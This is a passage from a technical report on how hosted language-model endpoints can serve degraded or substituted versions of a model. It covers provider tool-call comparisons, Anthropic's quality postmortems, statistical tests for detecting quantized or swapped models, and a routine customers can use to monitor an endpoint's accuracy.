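| Moonshot | reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | above 80% | 1,365 | 100% |
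| vLLM | above 80% | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| Baseten | above 80% | 1,243 | 72.5% |
| Together | above 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

The reasoning model, K2 Thinking, showed the opposite fault on one endpoint, Chutes, which called tools on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,958 for Moonshot. Its F1 score of 68.1% implies that it called tools on about 1,910 of the requests where Moonshot's endpoint did, plus roughly 1,750 others.

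Moonshot AI doesn't list the providers' precision, and the best-documented failure had nothing to do with it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran K2 0905 in vLLM and got only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's endpoint. There were three faults:

1. vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool.
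2. When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it to a different data type, and the chat template (the rules for turning a conversation into a prompt) inserted a stray piece of code into the prompt.
3. The parser rejected valid calls if the model wrote their ID numbers in a slightly unusual form.

Fixing the prompt raised the number of valid calls to 1,007 without any change to the weights, but 318 calls were still invalid. In some of them, the model tried to call tools that weren't included in the request. Moonshot's own service prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can generate, but vLLM had no such filter.

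The vLLM row in the table shows the repaired version. Baseten and Together are within about four points of its schema accuracy, so a missing filter would explain their results at least as well as low precision would. Nebius made only half the expected number of calls, which looks more like the first fault, but no one has published a diagnosis.

Moonshot later extended the test to cover reasoning and images. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking. In many of these cases, someone had chosen the wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly the software picks tokens. Moonshot's endpoint now enforces the correct ones. But Moonshot also found a large gap between its own endpoint and another company's on one benchmark, and then similar gaps at many providers. The new version has six checks:

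1. A preliminary test checks that the endpoint enforces the correct settings. A provider has to pass it before the others run.
2. OCRBench, which takes five minutes, tests whether the model can read text in images.
3. MMMU Pro tests whether the software prepares images properly.
4. AIME 2025 tests long answers.
5. The tool-call test is the one from the first verifier.
6. SWE-Bench tests complete programming tasks. Moonshot hasn't released this part.

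Moonshot includes AIME because long answers can expose KV cache bugs and quantization damage "that short benchmarks hide". It allows up to 98,304 tokens per answer and averages 32 runs. The controlled experiments support this choice, since compressed models often lost much more on AIME than on shorter tests. Such a test takes a lot of computing time, though, and all the checks together take about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each.

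The announcement gives an AIME score only for Moonshot's own endpoint (98.4%). The provider results above cover tool calls, so they show that endpoints for the same model differ, but not that any has lost reasoning ability.

### What a correct answer costs on a 4-bit endpoint

In 2026, the pseudonymous blogger collectgarbage tested whether 4-bit endpoints are worse at long reasoning and whether they save money, in *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*. The evidence is limited to one writer's test on 30 mathematics problems, but the writer fixed the main definitions before collecting data.

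The test covered GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Companies other than its developer had converted GLM 5.2 to 4 bits after training, while DeepSeek had trained V4 Flash to work at 4 bits. For each model, the writer compared the developer's own endpoint with two 4-bit endpoints from other providers. Each endpoint answered 30 problems from AIME and the hardest level of MATH-500 three times, for 90 answers per endpoint. An answer counted as a runaway if it reached 65,536 tokens without a usable result.

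| GLM 5.2 endpoint | Label | Solved, of 90 | Runaways | Listed output price | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | FP8 | 88 | 0 | reference | reference |
| DeepInfra | FP4 | 82 | 3 | 32% lower | 11% higher |
| Parasail | FP4 | 85 | 2 | the same | 40% higher |

The difference in accuracy is small and may be exaggerated. The writer kept only problems that the developer's endpoint had already solved once, which excludes any that only a 4-bit version would have solved. Three answers to one problem also provide less evidence than answers to three independent problems.

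The evidence on runaways is weaker still. Paired tests gave p-values of 0.25 and 0.50, as collectgarbage acknowledges. While problems were being selected, the FP8 reference ran away on 4 of 45 candidates (9%), a higher rate than either 4-bit endpoint had later. Those problems were then removed, so the FP8 reference's zero in the table partly reflects the selection.

The cost figures depend heavily on these few answers. Parasail's two runaways made up 27% of the total spent there, and without them its average cost per request would have been only 1% above Z.AI's. A similar calculation works for DeepInfra, whose typical answer was about 6% longer than Z.AI's. At 68% of the price, with 82 problems solved instead of 88, its relative cost would be about

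$$0.68 \times 1.06 \times \frac{88}{82} \approx 0.77,$$

a saving of 23%. The three runaways probably account for most of the difference between that and the 11% premium. A buyer who set a lower output limit would have lost much less money.

The extra length is the most convincing sign of a real change. DeepInfra's answers were longer than Z.AI's by more than chance would explain, and Parasail's were about 7% longer, though that result was borderline. These longer answers are consistent with the longer outputs that Lian and colleagues measured, but an earlier trial on easier problems found no difference. A statistical audit of shorter outputs also distinguished both 4-bit endpoints from Z.AI's.

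DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers were not clearly longer on either 4-bit endpoint. One of those endpoints was DeepInfra's, which makes it less likely that DeepInfra's software lengthens every model's answers. DeepInfra's list price for V4 Flash was 36% below DeepSeek's, and each correct answer cost 33% less. AtlasCloud charged the same price as DeepSeek but cost 15% more per solved problem because of a single runaway answer.

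collectgarbage concludes that buyers should prefer models trained for low precision. That is sensible advice, but this comparison adds little support for it. V4 Flash stores its experts in 4 bits and most of the rest in FP8, so endpoints labeled "FP8" and "FP4" may well be serving the same weights.

The runaway answers also differed from the overthinking that Lotfi and colleagues described, because they used hesitation words such as "wait" less often than normal answers did. The rate per thousand tokens was 1.09 in runaway answers and 1.45 in normal ones on DeepInfra's GLM endpoint, and 0.40 and 1.24 on Parasail's. If this holds beyond these five cases, penalizing hesitation words wouldn't prevent such runaways.

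A buyer who monitored reasoning length through the providers' reports could have missed the increase. The two GLM endpoints reported only 57 to 58% of the reasoning tokens they returned, although they billed for the correct total.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three overlapping faults and denies that the company ever lowers quality because of demand or server load.

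The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for texts of up to a million tokens. It began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers.

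The second fault, from August 25, occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. It caused errors that were easy to see, such as Thai or Chinese characters in some answers to English questions and syntax errors in some programs.

The third fault was much harder to see, because it could remove the best next token and leave the software to pick another plausible one. It developed in several steps:

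1. Claude computes the probability of each possible next token in 16-bit precision. The software then keeps the most probable tokens, up to a total of 99% or 99.9%, and picks one of them at random.
2. Anthropic ran these models on Google's TPU chips, which do some calculations natively in 32 bits. The compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, therefore converted some of the steps to 32 bits to save time.
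3. Steps that should have agreed on the most probable token were now working at different precisions. Sometimes they disagreed, and the most probable token dropped out.
4. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.
5. On August 26, 2025, it rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary.
6. The workaround had also been hiding a separate compiler bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for some batch sizes and configurations this method returned completely wrong results.

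A simplified example shows how the mismatch in step 3 can remove a token. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.7010, which the 16-bit format rounds to 0.6992. If one step records the highest probability as 0.7010 and the next keeps only tokens that reach it, the top token is removed because its 16-bit value is too low.

Ordinary quantization mostly changes which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely, but the compiler bug could remove a token that the model was almost certain about. If the model gives the correct next digit in a calculation a probability of 98% and the software drops that digit, the model has to write a wrong one, though the sentence around it can still read well.

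Anthropic confirmed the bug only in Claude Haiku 3.5. It suspected that some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 were affected too, but couldn't reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A benchmark that scores only final answers doesn't count a mistake that the model later corrects, though a user may notice it. The evaluations were also noisy, and misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered a score by less than a point even if every misrouted request had failed. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company has since said that it will run quality tests continuously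 on the systems that serve users, where they could catch a routing error.

None of these faults involved deliberate compression, and Anthropic gives no figures for how much accuracy users lost, so the case can't be used to estimate how often quantization harms a service. It does show that a loss can go unexplained for weeks at a company that tests its models regularly. The third fault also shows that shortcuts that seem harmless can be risky. Engineers had accepted the approximate method because its errors were supposed to affect only the least likely tokens.

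### What complaints can and can't establish

A similar wave of complaints in early 2026 had different causes. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The company says the models' weights were not the problem, since the API, through which other companies' software uses Claude, was unaffected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. On March 26, it tried to save computation by deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept working without its reasoning for earlier choices. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. It had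 found no harm in weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by April 20.

Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. By its account, it made medium effort the default on March 4, after its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at that setting, and it told users about the new default in the program. This is compatible with its statement only because it changed a setting and not a model.

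In both years, users noticed the decline before Anthropic could explain it, so their complaints were useful evidence that something had changed, but not of what caused it. The complaint "Claude has become less intelligent" is equally consistent with a compressed model, shorter reasoning, deleted history or a misrouted request. Individual experience can also mislead. In 2025, follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one person could get many bad answers in a row while a colleague saw nothing unusual. Anthropic says that in both cases it couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

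Complaints are a little more informative when they follow a known change of precision. According to collectgarbage, Umans offered a 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 for four days in June 2026 and withdrew it after users reported that its chains of thought collapsed before the context had grown long. The benchmarks published with that version were all within about a point of the FP8 results, but Umans objects that they covered too few of the model's actual uses. Quantization may plausibly have damaged the model's reasoning in a way the usual checks would miss. But a fault in how Umans served the new version could have produced the same complaints, and ruling that out would require running both versions on the same tasks in the same software.

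## Tests a user can run without access to the model

A customer of a hosted model sees the output text and sometimes a few token probabilities. Reading the text carefully is a weak test because a well-written solution can contain a wrong step. Even trained classifiers were poor at spotting solutions that had the right answer but were missing steps.

Statistical tests do better, but most of them check only whether an endpoint behaves differently from a reference copy of the model, not whether its answers are worse. A provider can change an endpoint's behavior without harming it, for example by changing the default temperature, which sets how randomly the software picks tokens. An endpoint can also match the reference on short answers but do worse on long ones.

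### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed comparing a sample of answers from the endpoint with a sample from a trusted copy, such as the published weights running on rented hardware. In the paper's simulations, the model continued 25 short Wikipedia extracts, in five languages, for up to 50 tokens each. Each sample contained 250 answers, an average of ten per extract.

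For every two answers to the same prompt, the software counts the positions where both have the same token. If both sides run the same model, two answers from opposite sides should match about as often as two from the same side. The test measures the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{RR} + \bar{k}_{EE} - 2\bar{k}_{RE},$$

where $\bar{k}_{RR}$ is the average number of matches between two reference answers, $\bar{k}_{EE}$ between two endpoint answers, and $\bar{k}_{RE}$ between one of each. If the averages are 12, 12 and 10, the MMD is 4. To find out whether chance could produce a 4, the software shuffles the answers between the two sides many times and recalculates. It flags the endpoint if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large.

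With ten answers per prompt, the test caught a median of 77.4% of altered models, including quantized and watermarked versions. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 each. Eleven endpoints produced output that differed from that of the weights Meta had released, and some differed more than a different language model would.

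The test can't distinguish quantization from a watermark or a mistake in the decoding settings, and there is no right answer to score when a model continues a Wikipedia paragraph. The result therefore doesn't mean that a third of the endpoints were worse.

### Methods with and without token probabilities

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways to detect a provider that secretly serves an 8-bit version of a model.

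| Method | What the user needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained text classifier | 10,000 training answers from each version | 49 to 52% correct, where guessing gives 50% |
| Asking the model what it is | Text only | Models named their family, but not reliably their size or precision |
| MMD | Text and a reference copy | Caught fewer than 20% of 8-bit substitutes for smaller models |
| Exact match with random choice turned off | Text and a reference copy | Commercial endpoints never matched a local copy exactly |
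| Comparing token log-probabilities | Probabilities and a reference copy | More sensitive, but values also vary with software and chips |

MMD worked better on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but it failed when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version. It detected the mixing about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate.

Benchmark scores rarely reveal an 8-bit substitute either, mainly because FP8 does little harm to the models tested. Llama-3-70B scored 88.4% on GSM8K in its original form and 87.5% in FP8, while Qwen2-72B scored 86.8% and 86.9%. This is good news for customers who care about quality but not about whether they received the model the contract promised. Cai and colleagues didn't test 4-bit versions or long reasoning, so the same may not hold for those.

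The largest reported drop was on MATH, where Llama-3-8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2%. However, the FP8 version got exactly the same score in all four runs, even though the software picked tokens partly at random. The runs probably weren't independent, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

A dishonest provider can also avoid detection by recognizing questions from public benchmarks and sending them to the original model, or by keeping the temperature secret so that users can't rule it out as the cause of a low score.

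Cai and colleagues consider log-probabilities the strongest evidence available from software alone. However, their main experiment measured how much the values vary between honest setups, not how often the method detects a quantized model. The method also requires a provider that returns log-probabilities. In March 2025, DeepSeek and OpenAI returned them for the 20 most probable tokens at each position, Together.ai returned them for one, and Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock returned none.

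Cai and colleagues therefore argue for hardware attestation. Some recent chips can run a model in a protected area and produce a signed record of the software and weights loaded there, which a customer can check against published values. On one H100 serving an 8-billion-weight Llama, running in the protected area cut total speed by 15% with one request at a time and by 3% with 64 at once. The provider has to offer attestation, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Attestation would also prove only which software and weights were loaded, not that the software worked correctly. Azure's old version of vLLM could have passed such a check while it ignored the reasoning-effort setting.

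### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. The prompts come from real conversations, so a provider can't easily tell them from ordinary traffic. The test works as follows:

1. The user sends 100 prompts to the endpoint, once each, and has a local reference copy answer each prompt 100 times. Answers are at most 30 tokens long.
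2. The reference copy scores every answer. At each position, it ranks all possible tokens by probability and takes the logarithm of the rank of the token in the answer. The score is the average. An answer made of the model's first, first, second and fifth choices scores $(0 + 0 + 0.69 + 1.61)/4 \approx 0.58$.
3. For each prompt, the software finds where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 reference scores. If it is higher than 62 of them and ties with none, its position is 0.62.
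4. If the two models are the same, the 100 positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The software sorts the $n$ positions from the smallest, $r_1$, to the largest, $r_n$, and measures how far they depart from an even spread:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i - \frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

A large value means the endpoint's answers are too predictable, too surprising or too varied for the reference model. The test flags the endpoint if an identical model would produce a value that large less than 5% of the time.

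Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from a quantized version from 0 to 100%, then averaged the detection rate over these mixtures. A test that caught every mixture with more than 60% quantized answers and none with less would score 0.4.

| Quantized version | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
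| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The rank test was clearly better than MMD for Gemma and only slightly better for Llama. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit Gemma or Mistral. When the prompts were programming tasks, the rank test's result for 4-bit Gemma fell to 0.136, below MMD's 0.170.

On live services, both tests flagged Llama-3.2-3B at Nebius and Novita. MMD flagged Mistral-7B at Hugging Face every time, but the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. The results differed because each answer was missing a space at the start, which shifted the text and reduced the number of matching positions. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD flagged Mistral-7B 21% of the time.

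### Random strings and single words

Two methods from 2026 rely on language models being bad at producing random output. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, which asks an endpoint for short random strings, such as 16 zeros and ones. A classifier learns each model's patterns from a trusted endpoint and a set of possible substitutes. IRIS counts an answer as a "tell" if it would be very unusual for the trusted endpoint.

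IRIS is one of the few methods with separate results for a change of precision. When Qwen3-0.6B ran in 4 bits instead of 16, 42% of its answers were tells. If the share of 4-bit traffic is $\varepsilon$ and the share of tells among 4-bit answers is $q$, the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of at least one tell is

$$m = \frac{\ln 20}{\varepsilon q}.$$

If 10% of traffic goes to the 4-bit version, the test needs 72 queries. In a second set of measurements, it needed 86 queries for the 0.6B model and 30 for a 4B model, whose 4-bit answers were all tells. The type of string requested also matters. Asking for a number up to 100 didn't expose the 4-bit 0.6B model.

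These query counts are too low for a real audit, because even an endpoint that always serves the 16-bit model produces some tells. In a comparison of two runs of the same 16-bit model, up to 3% of answers were tells. At that rate, 72 answers from such an endpoint have an 89% chance of including at least one. By a standard calculation, keeping both false alarms and misses to 5% takes 300 to 400 queries if the 4-bit version handles 10% of traffic, and about ten if it handles all of it.

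*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses even shorter answers. Its test prompts a model in four languages for one word, such as a random number from 1 to 100, a color or an animal, and compares how often each answer appears at the endpoint and at a trusted reference. When prompted for a number, Qwen3-Max returned 42 in all 30 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47.

Across 165 models, the equal error rate was 10.6% with about 120 queries and 7.3% with the full set of 40 question types. This is the rate at the cutoff where the test wrongly accepts a different model as often as it wrongly rejects the right one. Bruckner gives error rates only for telling different models apart, not for detecting changes of precision. Those would probably be higher, since a quantized model usually resembles its original more than it resembles another model. An audit of 240 queries costs a few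 cents at most.

### Harmless differences

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, note that honest providers use different temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties, so an endpoint can differ from the reference for legitimate reasons. After they recalibrated MMD and the rank test to tolerate this variation, neither test could use 200 short answers to detect an endpoint that answered 10% of requests with a different model. Their own method estimates the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still improbable. In the same short-answer audits, it detected one of the two main substitutes 33% of the time and the other 89% of the time.

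That method isn't suited to finding quantization, because it counts 4-bit weights as a legitimate variation. On short answers, it flagged FP4 endpoints in at most 1.3% of audits. On answers of up to 400 tokens, it flagged one FP4 endpoint for Gemma 52.5% of the time, but that endpoint also didn't apply the requested temperature and added its own system prompt.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asks about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge and compares the model's answers, including its consistent mistakes, with those from a reference. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that quantization tends to remove obscure facts first, so such questions may also be sensitive to a change of precision.

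Estimates of how many endpoints deviate depend heavily on the test:

| Study | Comparison | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Llama endpoints with Meta's weights | 11 of 31 |
| Fang and colleagues | Endpoints on six platforms with references | 7 of 28 |
| Bruckner | Pairs of providers serving the same model | 10 of 34 |
| Zhang and colleagues (IRIS) | Pairs of providers serving the same model | 14 of 15 |
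| *API-TAIL* | Ordinary Qwen and Gemma endpoints with local copies | None in more than 7% of audits |

In the IRIS audit, only one pair of endpoints matched, and both served Llama-3.3-70B at 16-bit. Two Mistral Nemo endpoints were perfectly distinguishable even though both were labeled FP8, so the label alone doesn't account for the differences.

The cutoff for the ten deviating pairs was the 5th percentile of distances between different models, so these pairs differ more than the most similar 5% of different-model pairs. Bruckner overstates this result by writing that they differ more than two distinct models typically do. One of the ten pairs was GPT-4 at OpenAI and at Azure, an authorized host.

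### Closed models

A customer can't run a reference copy of a closed model such as Claude, because only the developer has the weights. If a reseller serves the model, the customer can use the developer's own endpoint as the reference. Fang and colleagues put the cost of auditing a GPT-6 Astra endpoint this way at about $0.67, once they have collected the reference answers.

If the developer serves the model directly, a user can compare the endpoint only with itself at an earlier date. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to do this. The method finds prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to output either of two next tokens, then repeatedly checks which one it outputs. Even a small change in the model can change the result. The method costs a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that uses only text.

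Comparing a model's current test results with earlier ones can reveal a change but not its cause, which may be a legitimate update. The comparison also can't detect compression if the developer was already serving the compressed version when monitoring began.

### A monitoring routine

A customer without a reference copy can directly measure whether the endpoint gets worse at the customer's own kind of work by rerunning a fixed set of multi-step questions with known answers. The questions should be private, so that the provider can't recognize them and developers can't have trained on them. They should also need long solutions, because compressed models lost the most on those. The customer should choose the questions using one run and take the baseline score from a later one. If questions are chosen because the model answered them correctly, its score will usually be lower on the next run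 by chance alone.

Singh's formula also gives the number of questions the paired test needs to detect a drop, if the size of the drop replaces the margin. For an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the customer needs about 250 questions if 10% of answers flip from one run to the next ($6.18 \times 0.10 / 0.05^2$) and about 500 if 20% do. With new questions each time, the customer needs about 860 per round to detect a fall from 80% to 75%.

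Few customers have 500 suitable questions, but repeated runs can partly make up for that. Averaging four answers to each question cuts the number needed from 500 to about 125 if the changes between runs are random and the drop affects all questions about equally. If a few questions account for most of the drop, the customer needs more questions. With 50 questions, one answer each and a flip rate of 20%, the customer would probably detect only a drop of at least about 16 points.

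The customer should run the set at least twice at the start to measure the flip rate, then repeat it on a schedule with the same prompts, settings and output limit. It is better to spread each round over several hours or days, because requests sent in one session may all go to the same server. A customer who tests every week and reacts to every result below the 5% threshold has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so a bad result should be retested before complaining to the provider.

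Each record should include the date, the provider, the exact model name, the settings and the full output. The customer should count the tokens independently, because two of the endpoints that collectgarbage tested reported little more than half of the reasoning tokens they returned. The customer should also track median length and the share of unfinished answers separately from accuracy. A rise in either can be an early sign of trouble even if accuracy holds steady, although a change in the default reasoning effort could also cause it.

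When a score falls, running the same questions through other providers on the same day helps to locate the problem. If the score fell at only one provider, the fault is probably in how that provider serves the model. If it fell at all of them, the developer may have updated the model, or the user's own software may have changed. Some developers of open models also publish comparisons of providers, as Moonshot does with its vendor verifier. These comparisons don't identify quantization as the cause, but a user can switch providers without knowing the cause.

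A stable score doesn't make any single answer reliable, because a model that keeps solving 95% of the test questions still gets one in twenty wrong. Before acting on an important answer, a user should check it without relying on the model's explanation, by redoing the calculation in a spreadsheet, running the program on inputs whose correct outputs are known, or looking up the cited source. Asking the same model again is a weaker check, since it may repeat the mistake.
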